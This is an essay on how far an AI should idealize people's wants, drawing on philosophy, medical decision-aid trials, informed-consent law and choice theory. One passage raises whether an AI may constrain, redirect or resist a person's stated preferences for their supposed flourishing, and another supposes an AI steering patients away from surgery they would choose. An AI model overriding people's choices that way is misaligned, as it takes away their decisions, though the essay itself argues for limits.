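# Degrees of idealization: how far an AI should go beyond what people say they want

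## What it means to idealize a want

To idealize a want is to replace what a person asks for or chooses with what they would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew the facts, were calm, or had thought about the matter for longer. Philosophers have long used the idea in theories of well-being and of reasons for action. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the right things, adopted it because an AI that works for someone must interpret what that person wants, and the literal request is often a poor guide. They disagree about how far to idealize. Some would correct only the occasional false belief, while others have proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want after learning and reflecting far more than any living person has.

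Everyday help already involves a little idealization. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of someone who asks a friend to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade, supposes that the person would ask for lemonade if they knew what was there, and brings that. In another version, there is orange juice, but it is poisonous and the person does not know. Bringing it would fulfil the literal request without helping them.

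The philosopher Bernard Williams had used a similar case in *Internal and external reasons*, an essay in his 1981 collection *Moral Luck*. A man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix petrol with tonic and drink it, because he believes the petrol is gin. His want and his belief would explain his drinking it, and he would be acting rationally relative to that belief, but Williams thought it very odd to say that he has a reason to drink it. On Williams's account, a desire gives a person no reason to do something if the desire itself depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would serve it. Either condition can apply to the man, depending on how his want is described. If he wants to drink what is in the bottle, he has that desire only because of his mistake, and if he wants gin, petrol will not satisfy him.

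A person's expressed want is what they ask for, choose or say they prefer, taken as it stands. Idealization replaces it with the want they would have under stated better conditions, and it is deeper the further those conditions are from the person as they are now. The shallowest kind is factual correction, which only corrects false beliefs about the world and fills in missing ones. A man who reaches for a bottle he wrongly thinks contains gin needs only this kind, because he would put the bottle down if he smelled it, without anyone telling him what he ought to want.

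### What an AI could serve

An alignment target is whatever an AI system's makers mean it to serve or pursue. (In their 2024 paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman use the term more narrowly, for a data structure that can be turned into a model's training objective.) In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel considers the candidates for the simple case of one person and one AI. The AI could follow the person's instructions, but following them literally can go badly, as it did for King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow their intentions, but these may rest on misinformation. It could follow the preferences revealed by their behaviour, but these can reflect addiction or the low expectations of someone who has never had much.

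Problems like these lead to informed preferences, the ones a person would have with the relevant information, which Gabriel pairs with sound reasoning about means. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so the designer has to choose how to correct the wants people actually show. Informed preferences can also be harmful. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including hurting oneself or other people. An AI may therefore need limits that are separate from idealization. If it protects a victim by refusing to help with a cruel plan, it is weighing one person's want against another person's interests rather than idealizing anyone's want.

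### Means and ends

It matters a great deal whether a correction changes only a person's choice of means or also their intrinsic wants, the things they want for their own sake. Klingefjord and his co-authors give the example of someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The person looks for a place that is open and that allows the intimacy they value in the friendship. They want the intimacy for its own sake, but they care whether the restaurant is open only because they need somewhere to meet.

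Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the gin and petrol case concerns only means, since the man's end stays fixed and he learns from the information how to reach it. Donald Hubin, a philosopher whose view Sobel discusses, would in effect use information only for that purpose. For Hubin, a person's actual intrinsic wants carry the authority, together with the truth about what would satisfy them, and there is no need to consult wants the person would have only in other circumstances.

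This distinction is clear, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Sobel imagines a person who would love the taste of pineapple but has no desire to try it. Perhaps they already want pleasant tastes and would only be learning of a way to get one, or perhaps tasting pineapple would give them a new want. It is not obvious what fact about the person would settle this. Similarly, in the orange juice example, even a factual correction starts from a guess about the purpose of the request. Lemonade would satisfy someone who wanted a cold, sweet drink, but not someone halfway through baking an orange cake.

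### What an idealization can change

Most proposals for idealizing wants go beyond correcting mistakes about means. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) lists eight short cases in which a person's present attitude seems mistaken by that person's own standards. He considers only one of them, Alfred and his puppy, to be straightforwardly a mistake about means. The table sorts the cases by what would have to change in the person. Two further conditions, more time and other people's company, come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at.

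| What changes | Better condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | True beliefs in place of false or missing ones | Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness, the work of mischievous aliens, and Alfred would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. |
| Beliefs about oneself | Knowing where one's feelings come from | Betty feels passionately about a cause. She would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. |
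| Vividness of imagination | Picturing what one already knows | Denny knows that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives in expectation, but leans towards buying a grand piano. He would give the money if he pictured those lives more vividly. |
| Consistency | Wants and judgments that fit together | Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays to swap holiday tickets accordingly. Giovanni condemns letting a child drown to save an expensive suit, accepts buying a suit when the money could save a distant child, and sees no moral difference between the cases. If he had to give up one of these views, it would be the last. |
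| Emotional state | Calm | A boulder has trapped Ernesto, who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He badly does not want to. Reflecting dispassionately, he would want himself to do it. |
| Self-control | The will to act on one's own judgment | Ernesto again, if he has already judged that he should cut and cannot bring himself to start. |
| Desires about desires | Having the desires one wants to have | Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she did not. |
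| Arguments considered | Having heard the objections | Cindy tries to raise average well-being. If she learned more about the odd implications of that aim, she would try to raise the total instead. |
| Time | Longer or faster thought | A person plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought they would prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. |
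| Company | Growing and deciding among other people | Yudkowsky would not predict the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. |

Denny and Harriet show that idealizing a want soon takes more than getting the facts right. Denny already has the relevant information, including the price. Harriet may have no illusions about her co-worker or herself, but her malice conflicts with a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have or act on. Williams also went beyond correcting false beliefs. He allowed that a person might lose a desire after imagining more concretely what satisfying it would involve, and that imagination can also create new desires.

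Depth, then, has several dimensions. One idealization is clearly deeper than another if it goes at least as far on every row of the table and further on at least one. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. Imagine two improved versions of a woman bidding for a house at an auction. One has read the surveyor's report on the damp in the cellar but is still caught up in the bidding, while the other hasn't seen the report but has gone home and slept on the decision. The informed bidder might keep bidding, but with a lower limit, while the calm one might decide that she never wanted to live on that street. Neither is the deeper idealization, so an AI acting for the woman would have to decide whether ignorance or excitement was distorting her judgment in this purchase. Yudkowsky's notion of distance provides a single scale by measuring something else, roughly how hard it would be to explain the idealized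 want to the person as they are now, but two wants can be equally hard to explain for different reasons.

### Evidence of the good, or what makes it good

Suppose an AI could reliably tell what a person would want under some of these conditions. One reason to care about this idealized want is that it is evidence of what is good for the person. A more ambitious reason is that it makes the thing good for them. Subjective theories of well-being make this second claim. In Sobel's formulation, something is good for a person because they have the right sort of desire for it, and the desire grounds this fact rather than merely tracking it.

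The philosopher David Enoch has an objection to the ambitious answer, which Sobel sets out at length. A person who wants to know the time has good reason to charge their watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to repair. Enoch thinks the same is true of wants. If wants are what make things good, there seems to be no reason to improve them first, and those who insist on it are probably relying on some independent idea of the right answer.

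Sobel replies with the example of a test to find out which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. A careful tester cleanses the taster's palate between flavours, makes sure the taster is equally hungry for each, and varies the order. These precautions are meant to ensure that the taster reacts to what the ice cream is really like, and they don't assume that there is a flavour the taster ought to like. On this view, idealizing a want is likewise meant to give the person an accurate forecast of what living with an option would be like, because a want that rests on a false picture of the option is in a sense a want for the thing in the picture.

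This seems a good answer for Alfred and Denny. It is much weaker for Harriet, whose picture of her co-worker's suffering may be perfectly accurate, or for Ernesto, if he knows exactly what cutting off his hand would mean and still cannot do it. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot ensure an accurate forecast. So his defence supports better information and imagination, but anyone who wants to add self-control or nobler desires needs another argument.

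An AI designer may not need to settle this dispute. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that satisfying preferences can be evidence of well-being whatever theory of welfare is true, a position that Gil Hersch examines in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* (2015). The evidence is good only when people are concerned with their own interests in the matter and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Some idealizations can be understood as attempts to bring about those conditions. A designer who sees them that way needs idealized preferences to be a reliable indicator of well-being, and can stay neutral on what well-being is.

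But if an idealized want is only one piece of evidence, a designer can weigh it against others, such as medical outcomes, what people in the same position later said they regretted, or the person's own protest. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a related complaint about factual matters. They think asking people what they would prefer if a certain belief of theirs were false improves on ordinary feedback, but only partly, because people's prior opinions can distort their answers and accuracy still depends on what people prefer. They would rather score an AI's accuracy against the world, for example by how well its forecasts turn out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) opposes treating preferences as the basic standard for AI. Someone could accept both criticisms and still consult idealized wants, as long as they didn't treat those wants as always decisive.

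### What would count as a reason to stop

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system might acceptably constrain, redirect or resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. An answer that appeals to what the person would want under better conditions needs a limit on how far the idealization should go. Nearly everyone would bring the lemonade. Far fewer people would let a machine overrule them based on what they would think after a thousand years of reflection, and Carlsmith doubts that any idealization procedure has a special claim to obedience. Is there a principled limit somewhere in between?

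A limit on idealization needs a better justification than that the results look right up to that point and wrong after it. Relying on that would be the kind of patching Enoch complains about, choosing the verdicts first and fitting the procedure to them. The reason for a limit should identify something that changes there. Predictions of what the person would want may become too unreliable to act on, or the person may no longer see the result as having anything to do with them. The process may start to change intrinsic wants, or to require value judgments that the person never made and the designer has to supply. The reason must also justify going as far as the limit. If a worry about paternalism is broad enough to rule out the lemonade case, it is an argument against idealizing at all.

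Yudkowsky writes in his paper that a person helping a friend should not try to extrapolate, or predict, what the friend would want beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at such predictions and too inclined to interfere in each other's lives "for their own good". These reasons concern only the helper's failings, so they would be weaker for an AI that predicted people well and had no urge to meddle. Yudkowsky himself thought that machines call for different precautions. A designer who wanted to hold an AI to the same limit would therefore need a further reason.

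## Decision aids and informed consent in medicine

A doctor who wonders what a patient would want if they knew the facts can often tell the patient the facts and ask. In medicine, researchers can therefore measure how factual correction affects people's choices, whereas elsewhere they would have to predict it. They have run more than two hundred randomized trials of patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites for people facing a medical choice that has no single right answer. An aid sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps patients work out which matter most to them.

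### Inside a decision aid

University of Michigan Health's *Prostate Cancer Screening* is an aid for men in their fifties and sixties deciding whether to have a PSA test, a blood test for a protein whose level prostate cancer can raise. It is a "Decision Point", a six-step format described by its developer, Healthwise (2009). The reader gets the facts, compares the options and reads stories by people who faced a similar decision. He then records his feelings and concerns and moves a slider to show which way he is leaning. A quiz checks how much he has learned and how confident he is, and at the end he can print a summary for his doctor.

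The facts themselves look much like those in the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Is Prostate Cancer Screening Right for You?*, a one-page leaflet based on evidence from 2018. It describes what happens to 1,000 men aged 55 to 69 over the 10 to 15 years after doctors offer them screening. Of these men, 240 get a positive PSA result and biopsies find cancer in 100, though between 20% and 50% of those cancers would never have grown, spread or done harm. Eighty men have surgery or radiation, some at once and some after monitoring. Fifty develop erectile dysfunction and 15 develop urinary incontinence. Screening keeps the cancer from spreading to other organs in three men and prevents about one death from it, while five men die of it despite treatment.

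A man could know all of this and still not know what to do. One man may dread cancer so much that he would accept a fair risk of impotence for a one-in-a-thousand chance of avoiding death from it, while another may find that trade absurd. The steps on feelings and leanings are included because the choice depends on how each man weighs the outcomes as well as on the numbers.

The numbers also change. Cancer Research UK's *Modelling the outcomes of prostate cancer screening* (2025) covers a newer procedure, in which men with a positive PSA test have an MRI scan before any biopsy. Of 1,000 men aged 50 to 60, only 28 receive a cancer diagnosis. Up to 20 of the 1,000 are probably overdiagnosed, and screening saves up to two lives. The two sets of figures cover different ages and periods, so the scan doesn't explain the whole gap. Cochrane's *Screening modestly reduces prostate cancer deaths* (May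 2026) reports on a review that found about two fewer deaths per 1,000 men. The previous edition of the review had not found enough evidence of any reduction. The change is mostly due to longer follow-up, which was 23 years in the trial that supplied the mortality figures.

Two men could thus each make an informed choice, ten years apart, based on quite different facts. Anyone working out what a person would want "if they knew the facts" has to say whether "the facts" means the best evidence available today, which is all a doctor can provide, or the truth as it may eventually emerge.

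### What patients learn and what they choose

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has pooled trials of decision aids since 2003. For the latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Stacey, Lewis and colleagues pooled 209 trials covering 71 decisions and 107,698 participants. Compared with people who received usual care, people who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They also felt clearer about their values, and fewer of them left the decision to the clinician.

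The result closest to an informed preference is the match between what people value and what they choose. Users of an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values, an absolute gain of about 19 percentage points. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* expresses only moderate confidence in this figure because only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. The usual measure of the match is also partly a test of knowledge. Researchers most often count a choice as a success if the person knows enough about the options and acts in line with their attitude, for instance by thinking well of a screening test and having it. An aid that taught people the facts would therefore raise this score even if it did nothing to bring their actions closer to their attitudes.

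Regret differed by only about one point on a 100-point scale, well within chance. This is a little disappointing, since people who choose in line with their values might be expected to regret their choices less. But regret also depends on the outcome, and a man whose treatment leaves him incontinent may regret choosing it even if he knew the risk. The result still counts against the worry that hearing about every harm will make people regret their choices more.

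The 2017 edition of the Cochrane review (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues) pooled data on people's choices to see whether those who were better informed chose differently. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) did the same for elective surgery, meaning operations that patients can schedule in advance.

| Choice | Change among people given an aid (95% confidence interval) | Trials | Source |
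|---|---|---|---|
| Major elective surgery | 14% fewer (25% fewer to no change) | 18 | Stacey, Légaré and colleagues |
| PSA screening | 12% fewer (20% to 2% fewer) | 10 | Stacey, Légaré and colleagues |
| Starting a new diabetes medication | 65% more (6% to 156% more) | 4 | Stacey, Légaré and colleagues |
| Other tests and screening | Mostly no difference | | Stacey, Légaré and colleagues |
| Elective surgery of all kinds | 3% fewer (10% fewer to 4% more) | 42 | Cheng and colleagues |
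| Hip or knee replacement | 1% more (11% fewer to 15% more) | 6 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Lower-back surgery | 30% fewer (51% fewer to 1% more) | 2 | Cheng and colleagues |
| Hysterectomy, or preventive removal of breasts or ovaries | 12% more (1% to 24% more) | 5 | Cheng and colleagues |

It is unclear whether informed patients want less surgery, though earlier evidence suggested that they do. The 2014 edition of the Cochrane review found that decision aids reduced the choice of surgery by 21%, but three years later the estimate was 14%. In the larger set of surgical trials that Cheng and colleagues pooled, 46.7% of patients with an aid chose the invasive option, compared with 47.9% of those without one. The reviews used different criteria for including trials, so the decline isn't a clean trend, and Cheng and colleagues rate their own evidence on this effect as very uncertain. The differences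 between operations may also be due to chance. A designer who relied only on the 2014 figure to build an AI that acts on what patients "would want if informed" might have steered many people away from operations they would have chosen.

Information can change individual patients' choices even when the average change is close to zero. If ten patients in a hundred decide against an operation after reading about it and ten others decide in favour, the total stays the same. Cheng and colleagues found some sign of this kind of sorting in the four trials that measured whether choices matched patients' values. Patients with an aid were about twice as likely to make a matching choice, although the size of the effect varied widely between trials.

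Other people learn a lot from a decision aid but still make the choice they were already going to make. Riches, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *The Meaning of Screening*, interviewed 17 pregnant women who had used an app about prenatal screening for conditions such as Down syndrome. Thirteen had heard of the test, but few knew much about it, and three had thought of it as a way to learn the baby's sex. About half said the app supported a decision they had already made, and one woman used it to persuade her husband.

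A recent Danish trial found the opposite pattern, in which patients' choices differed between groups but their knowledge did not. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to go through a booklet on hip or knee replacement with their patients or to consult as usual. A week later, 58% of patients in both groups counted as well informed. Yet after the consultation, 65% of patients in the booklet group were due to have surgery, compared with 87% in the usual-consultation group. By six months the gap had narrowed, with 79% and 88% having had surgery, a difference that could be due to chance.

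If the booklet caused the difference, it probably didn't do so by correcting the beliefs covered in the five-question test. Perhaps patients had not seen declining surgery as a real option until a surgeon showed them the options side by side. Or the groups may have differed from the start, since only ten surgeons used the booklet and their knee patients rated their own health higher. Either way, a change in what people choose after receiving information is poor evidence that the information corrected a mistake.

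### Knowing a fact and picturing it

Dementia presents a different problem, because a healthy person can know what the advanced stage involves without being able to picture it realistically. In *Video Decision Support Tool for Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (2009), Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues tested whether seeing the condition affects what care people want. They recruited 200 people aged 65 or over from clinics in Boston and gave them all a verbal description of advanced dementia. Ninety-four, chosen at random, also watched a video of a patient with the condition interacting with family and caregivers. Everyone then said what care they would want if they reached that state.

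Of those who had only heard the description, 64% chose comfort care, which treats symptoms without trying to prolong life, compared with 86% of those who had also seen the video. In the first group, 14% chose resuscitation, ventilation or other life-prolonging care, compared with 4% in the second. Volandes's explanation, in Medical Xpress' *Video can help patients make end-of-life decisions* (2009), was that the decision is abstract and "the video makes it real".

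When the researchers asked again six weeks later, 29% of those re-interviewed in the verbal group had changed their minds, compared with 6% in the video group. The video group's answers were also more consistent on a measure of agreement that allows for chance (0.79 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the difference probably didn't arise only because nearly all of them had picked the same option. The people who had only heard the description seem to have been partly guessing at what they wanted.

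Volandes and colleagues also found that the video group knew more about the disease afterwards, so some of the effect may come from ordinary learning rather than from picturing the disease. The same is true of a 2016 trial by El-Jawahri and colleagues, which appears in the review *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions*. The 246 participants in that trial were in hospital with advanced heart failure, so the decision was much closer to them. Among those who received a video and a checklist as well as a verbal description, 68% would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of those who received only the description. The group that received the video and checklist also scored higher on knowledge.

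It is harder to tell whether the video corrected people's picture of dementia or only strengthened one picture of it. Someone chose which patient to film and on what sort of day. A film of a contented patient humming along to the radio, or of a family grateful for an extra year, might have moved people the other way. Stable answers don't show that the video was accurate, because a misleading image can also have a lasting effect. The participants couldn't check the video against their own experience either, because none of them had dementia, as Volandes acknowledged in MDedge's *Alzheimer's Video Affects Care Preferences*. The philosophical case for idealization that the previous section took from Sobel depends on accurate acquaintance with the options, and vividness is only part of that.

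I therefore think the video is a deeper and riskier idealization than the leaflet. A reader can check a number against the trial it came from, but there is no comparable way to check whether a scene is representative.

### Where the law stops

Doctors can't tell patients everything, so courts have had to decide which facts they must disclose. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court considered the case of a surgeon who had operated on a nineteen-year-old's back without mentioning a risk of paralysis of about 1%. The young man was paralysed afterwards. The court held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding about the treatment. It rejected the idea that medical custom should determine what doctors disclose.

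The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in 2015 in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she believed that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The obstetrician had a fair idea of what Montgomery would want if she were informed, and withheld the information partly for that reason. The court held that doctors should disclose a risk when knowing about it is likely to change the patient's decision.

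Both tests involve a modest idealization, because the doctor has to imagine what would matter to a person who understood the situation. But the doctor uses that only to decide what to tell the patient. Once the patient has heard it, their actual decision is what counts legally. They can refuse the treatment even if it would save their life and the doctor is sure they would accept it after another month's thought. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision is not in itself a sign that someone is unable to decide. Capacity depends on whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice.

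Patients can also decline the information. The judges in *Montgomery* compared this to ignoring the leaflet that comes with a medicine. The University of Michigan aid likewise opens with a note that the reader may simply want to follow his doctor's recommendation. Someone who says "I'd rather not know, do what you think best" has said how they want the decision made, and filling every gap in their knowledge would override that.

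Courts predict what a patient would have chosen if informed only after the event, when it is too late to ask. To win damages, a patient must usually show that disclosure would have made a difference, so the court has to decide what they would have done. The judges in *Canterbury* distrusted what injured patients say with hindsight and asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. In *Montgomery* the judges concluded that this particular woman would have chosen a caesarean. The two approaches can give different answers for anyone with unusual values, and an AI that predicts informed preferences would also have to choose whether to model a standard person or the individual.

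This stopping point meets the previous section's test because disclosure changes the situation. The doctor may be the only one who knows that a risk exists until the patient is told. The patient can then speak for themselves, so guessing what they would say adds little. The argument is weaker where the conversation has failed. A signed form shows that somebody disclosed the facts, but the patient may have understood very little of them. The judges in *Montgomery* saw this problem and said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding the patient with technical detail. Disclosure also does not help when patients understand everything and still want something different at the moment of decision, as can happen with pain relief in labour. The American College of Preventive Medicine deals with changes of mind simply, by reminding men on the signature page of its PSA guide that they can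 always reconsider.

### Can information be neutral?

The law's approach works best if the doctor can supply facts without also supplying a conclusion. NHS England's *Why decision support tools?* describes the tools in roughly these terms, saying that they do not favour any option and "do not aim to influence the decisions people make". The same page calls them a core part of the plan for clearing the backlog of operations after the pandemic, because they help to ensure that only people who want surgery have it. A health service can consistently give balanced information and hope that it shortens the queue. But that hope gives the service a reason to prefer patients to decline surgery, and the service also chooses the tools.

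Even an honest and disinterested author has to choose how to present a number. ecancer's *Long-term European study confirms PSA screening saves lives* leads with a 13% lower death rate from prostate cancer among screened men in a 23-year trial. The National Center for Health Research's *Are Prostate Cancer Screenings Necessary?* reports that 1.6% of unscreened men and 1.4% of screened men in the same trial died of prostate cancer, and adds that many more died of other causes. Both versions are accurate, and the ecancer page also gives the absolute reduction, 0.22%. But a man who remembers only "13%" will probably be more eager to take the test than one who remembers the absolute figures.

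Barbara McNeil and colleagues showed in 1982 that wording can greatly change which treatment people prefer. They asked participants to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between radiation and surgery, which carried some risk of immediate death but offered better long-term survival. When the results were given as numbers of people who lived, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same results were given as numbers who died. Doctors were as susceptible as anyone else. Peter Ubel and colleagues found in 2010 that order can matter too. Women's opinion of tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer, depended on whether they read about its risks or its benefits first.

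Some influences on choice carry hardly any information. Halvorsrud, Fowler and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of invitations to cancer screening in *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*. The odds of attending were 88% higher when the invitation came with a booked appointment than when people had to arrange one, and 35% higher when their own doctor had signed the letter. The signature may tell people that a doctor they trust approves, but the booking only saves them a phone call. Most of the trials had a high or unclear risk of bias, though it would be surprising if the basic effect were not real.

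The options a decision aid includes also influence patients' choices, which is easy to miss. Several of the tools in *Shared decision-making and patient decision aids in knee osteoarthritis*, a 2026 review, cover only non-surgical treatments. Some doctors doubt that patients should be offered a neutral list of options at all. In *PSA Screening*, Lin (2025) calls shared decision-making about the test a flawed approach, and notes that the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force simply advised against the test from 2012 to 2018 and that fewer men had it in those years.

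Factual correction can still help. An aid can give survival and death rates together, use the same denominator throughout and show the numbers as rows of icons. A helper can also present the facts in two ways and see whether the person makes the same choice. If they do, the choice probably doesn't depend on the wording. If they don't, there may be no single thing that the person would want "if informed", and any AI that reported one would itself have chosen the framing that produced it.

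Values clarification, the part of an aid that helps people work out what matters to them, is supposed to protect against this by giving readers their own values to weigh the numbers against, but it often fails. *Exploring Values Clarification and Health-Literate Design in Patient Decision Aids* (Ayre, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the most common exercises, listing pros and cons and rating the importance of different values, do not lead people to choices that fit their values. Exercises that explicitly tell people whether their choice matches their answers seem more promising.

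Ayre and colleagues built a decision aid for people considering surgery for sciatica, where an operation probably brings faster relief but no better result in the long run. The user moves a series of sliders, including one that runs from manageable to unmanageable pain. A bar chart puts the strongest answers at the top, and if they favor one option, that option appears in darker type. The user then chooses, and the tool shows whether the choice fits the answers. Users can also rewrite the wording of any slider and add their own reasons.

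This goes beyond factual correction, because it prompts people to make their wants and choices consistent. It also relies on the designers' judgment that unmanageable pain counts towards surgery and manageable pain against it. That seems reasonable for most people, though perhaps not for someone in agony who is terrified of anaesthetics. It helps that the wording is editable and that a mismatch only produces a message, so the person can still go ahead.

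### When a machine does the explaining

Some decision aids already use machine predictions. Cheng and colleagues counted 12 surgical trials whose aids used some form of artificial intelligence, five of them to forecast how patients would feel after the operation. A personal forecast may change little, even though it ought to be more useful than an average. Zhou, Patten and colleagues (2024) gave a predictive tool to some of 211 people with knee arthritis and six months later found no significant difference in willingness to have surgery (*Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis*).

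A language model can go further and answer questions. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of how much this helps, with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios and had to say what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted them named one in fewer than 35%, and did no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out necessary details and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions.

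The participants were imagining an illness, not consenting to treatment, and the models dated from 2024. Current models have far more medical knowledge and may be better at getting people to say more. But the gap was between what the model knew and what the person ended up believing, and more medical knowledge won't close that gap by itself. A conversation is also harder to check for bias than a leaflet, because each patient has a different one. The quiz in the PSA aid suggests a partial remedy. Before anyone treats a patient's answer as informed, the model could ask the patient to explain the options and main risks in their own words, then go back over whatever they missed.

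## Repairing circular and inconsistent choices

A person can understand every option and still have preferences that don't fit together. Suppose a woman looking for a flat prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She may have reached these preferences sensibly, by comparing two flats at a time and preferring whichever is better on at least two of price, size and journey to work. A is the cheapest and C the most expensive. B is the largest and A the smallest. C has the shortest journey and B the longest. So A beats B on price and journey, B beats C on price and size, and C beats A on size and journey.

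More facts won't help her, because she has them all. An AI that rents a flat on her behalf must break the circle somewhere.

### The money pump and the three repairs

The standard argument against circular preferences is the money pump. Suppose the woman has flat A. She prefers C, so she would pay, say, £10 to swap. She prefers B to C, so she pays another £10 to move to B, and she prefers A to B, so she pays £10 more to move back to A. She now has the flat she started with and is £30 poorer, although she preferred the new flat at every step, and someone could offer her the same trades again.

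Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden concluded in 2001 that money-pump arguments are generally invalid, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) note in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. One difficulty is that a person who foresees the later offers can turn down the first. Even if the argument works, the woman can stop the pump by refusing any one of the three swaps, so it gives her a reason to break the circle but doesn't show where she should break it.

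| Choice she reverses | Ranking that results | Flat she should rent |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | A |
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |

Each of these rankings keeps two of her three choices, and each flat comes first in one of them. The other three possible rankings would overturn two choices, so a rule of changing as few choices as possible excludes them. The rule does not choose among the first three, so an AI could rent her any of the flats and truthfully report that it had made her preferences consistent.

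A natural suggestion is to give up the weakest preference. If someone would pay £50 a month extra for A over B and £40 for B over C, but only £5 for C over A, she should probably give up her preference for C over A. This is sensible, but it relies on how much she cares about each comparison, which is a further fact about her and has nothing to do with consistency.

### Savage's second thoughts

The most famous repair of an inconsistency began in Paris in May 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage to choose between Gambles 1 and 2 below, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage was presenting his theory of rational choice at the same conference. Allais described the gambles by their probabilities, but the table shows them as a lottery with 100 tickets, which is how Savage later viewed them.

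| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do, and so broke one of his own axioms. The axiom rests on what he called the sure-thing principle, the idea that outcomes two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair of gambles, and without those tickets the two choices are identical. On reflection, Savage switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error, though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

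Savage could equally have become consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich and colleagues look for an error that would explain why his preference for Gamble 4 was the mistaken one, and find none. He had not misread the sums or the probabilities, and he had not given in to temptation. He changed that preference because he approved of looking at the gambles as tickets, and somebody else might not.

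Savage's own illustration has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the added cost seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. Savage takes the temptation to be the error, but perhaps people worry too much about small sums and the man's first judgment was the better one.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

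In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published a test of whether other people would change their choices as Savage had. They gave 29 participants hypothetical gambles like Allais's, and 59% chose as Savage first had. These participants then read a case for the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr S, while the others read a case for Allais's pattern by a fictional Dr A. When they chose again, most people in both groups kept their original answers. Dr A was slightly more persuasive, but with so few participants that means little.

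*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a second experiment by the same pair, in which participants read both arguments before choosing. The participants rated the argument against the sure-thing principle as more compelling, but most followed the principle in the Allais problem. Researchers still disagree about whether people accept the principle once they have heard the case for it.

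Circular choices seem easier to give up. In 1969, Tversky found that undergraduates often made them. When he pointed this out, the students endorsed transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the principles first and so avoided persuading anyone. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw six rules of rational choice as diagrams with coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They then chose among lotteries the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Finally, they saw every conflict between a rule they had selected and their lottery choices. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both,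 or change nothing.

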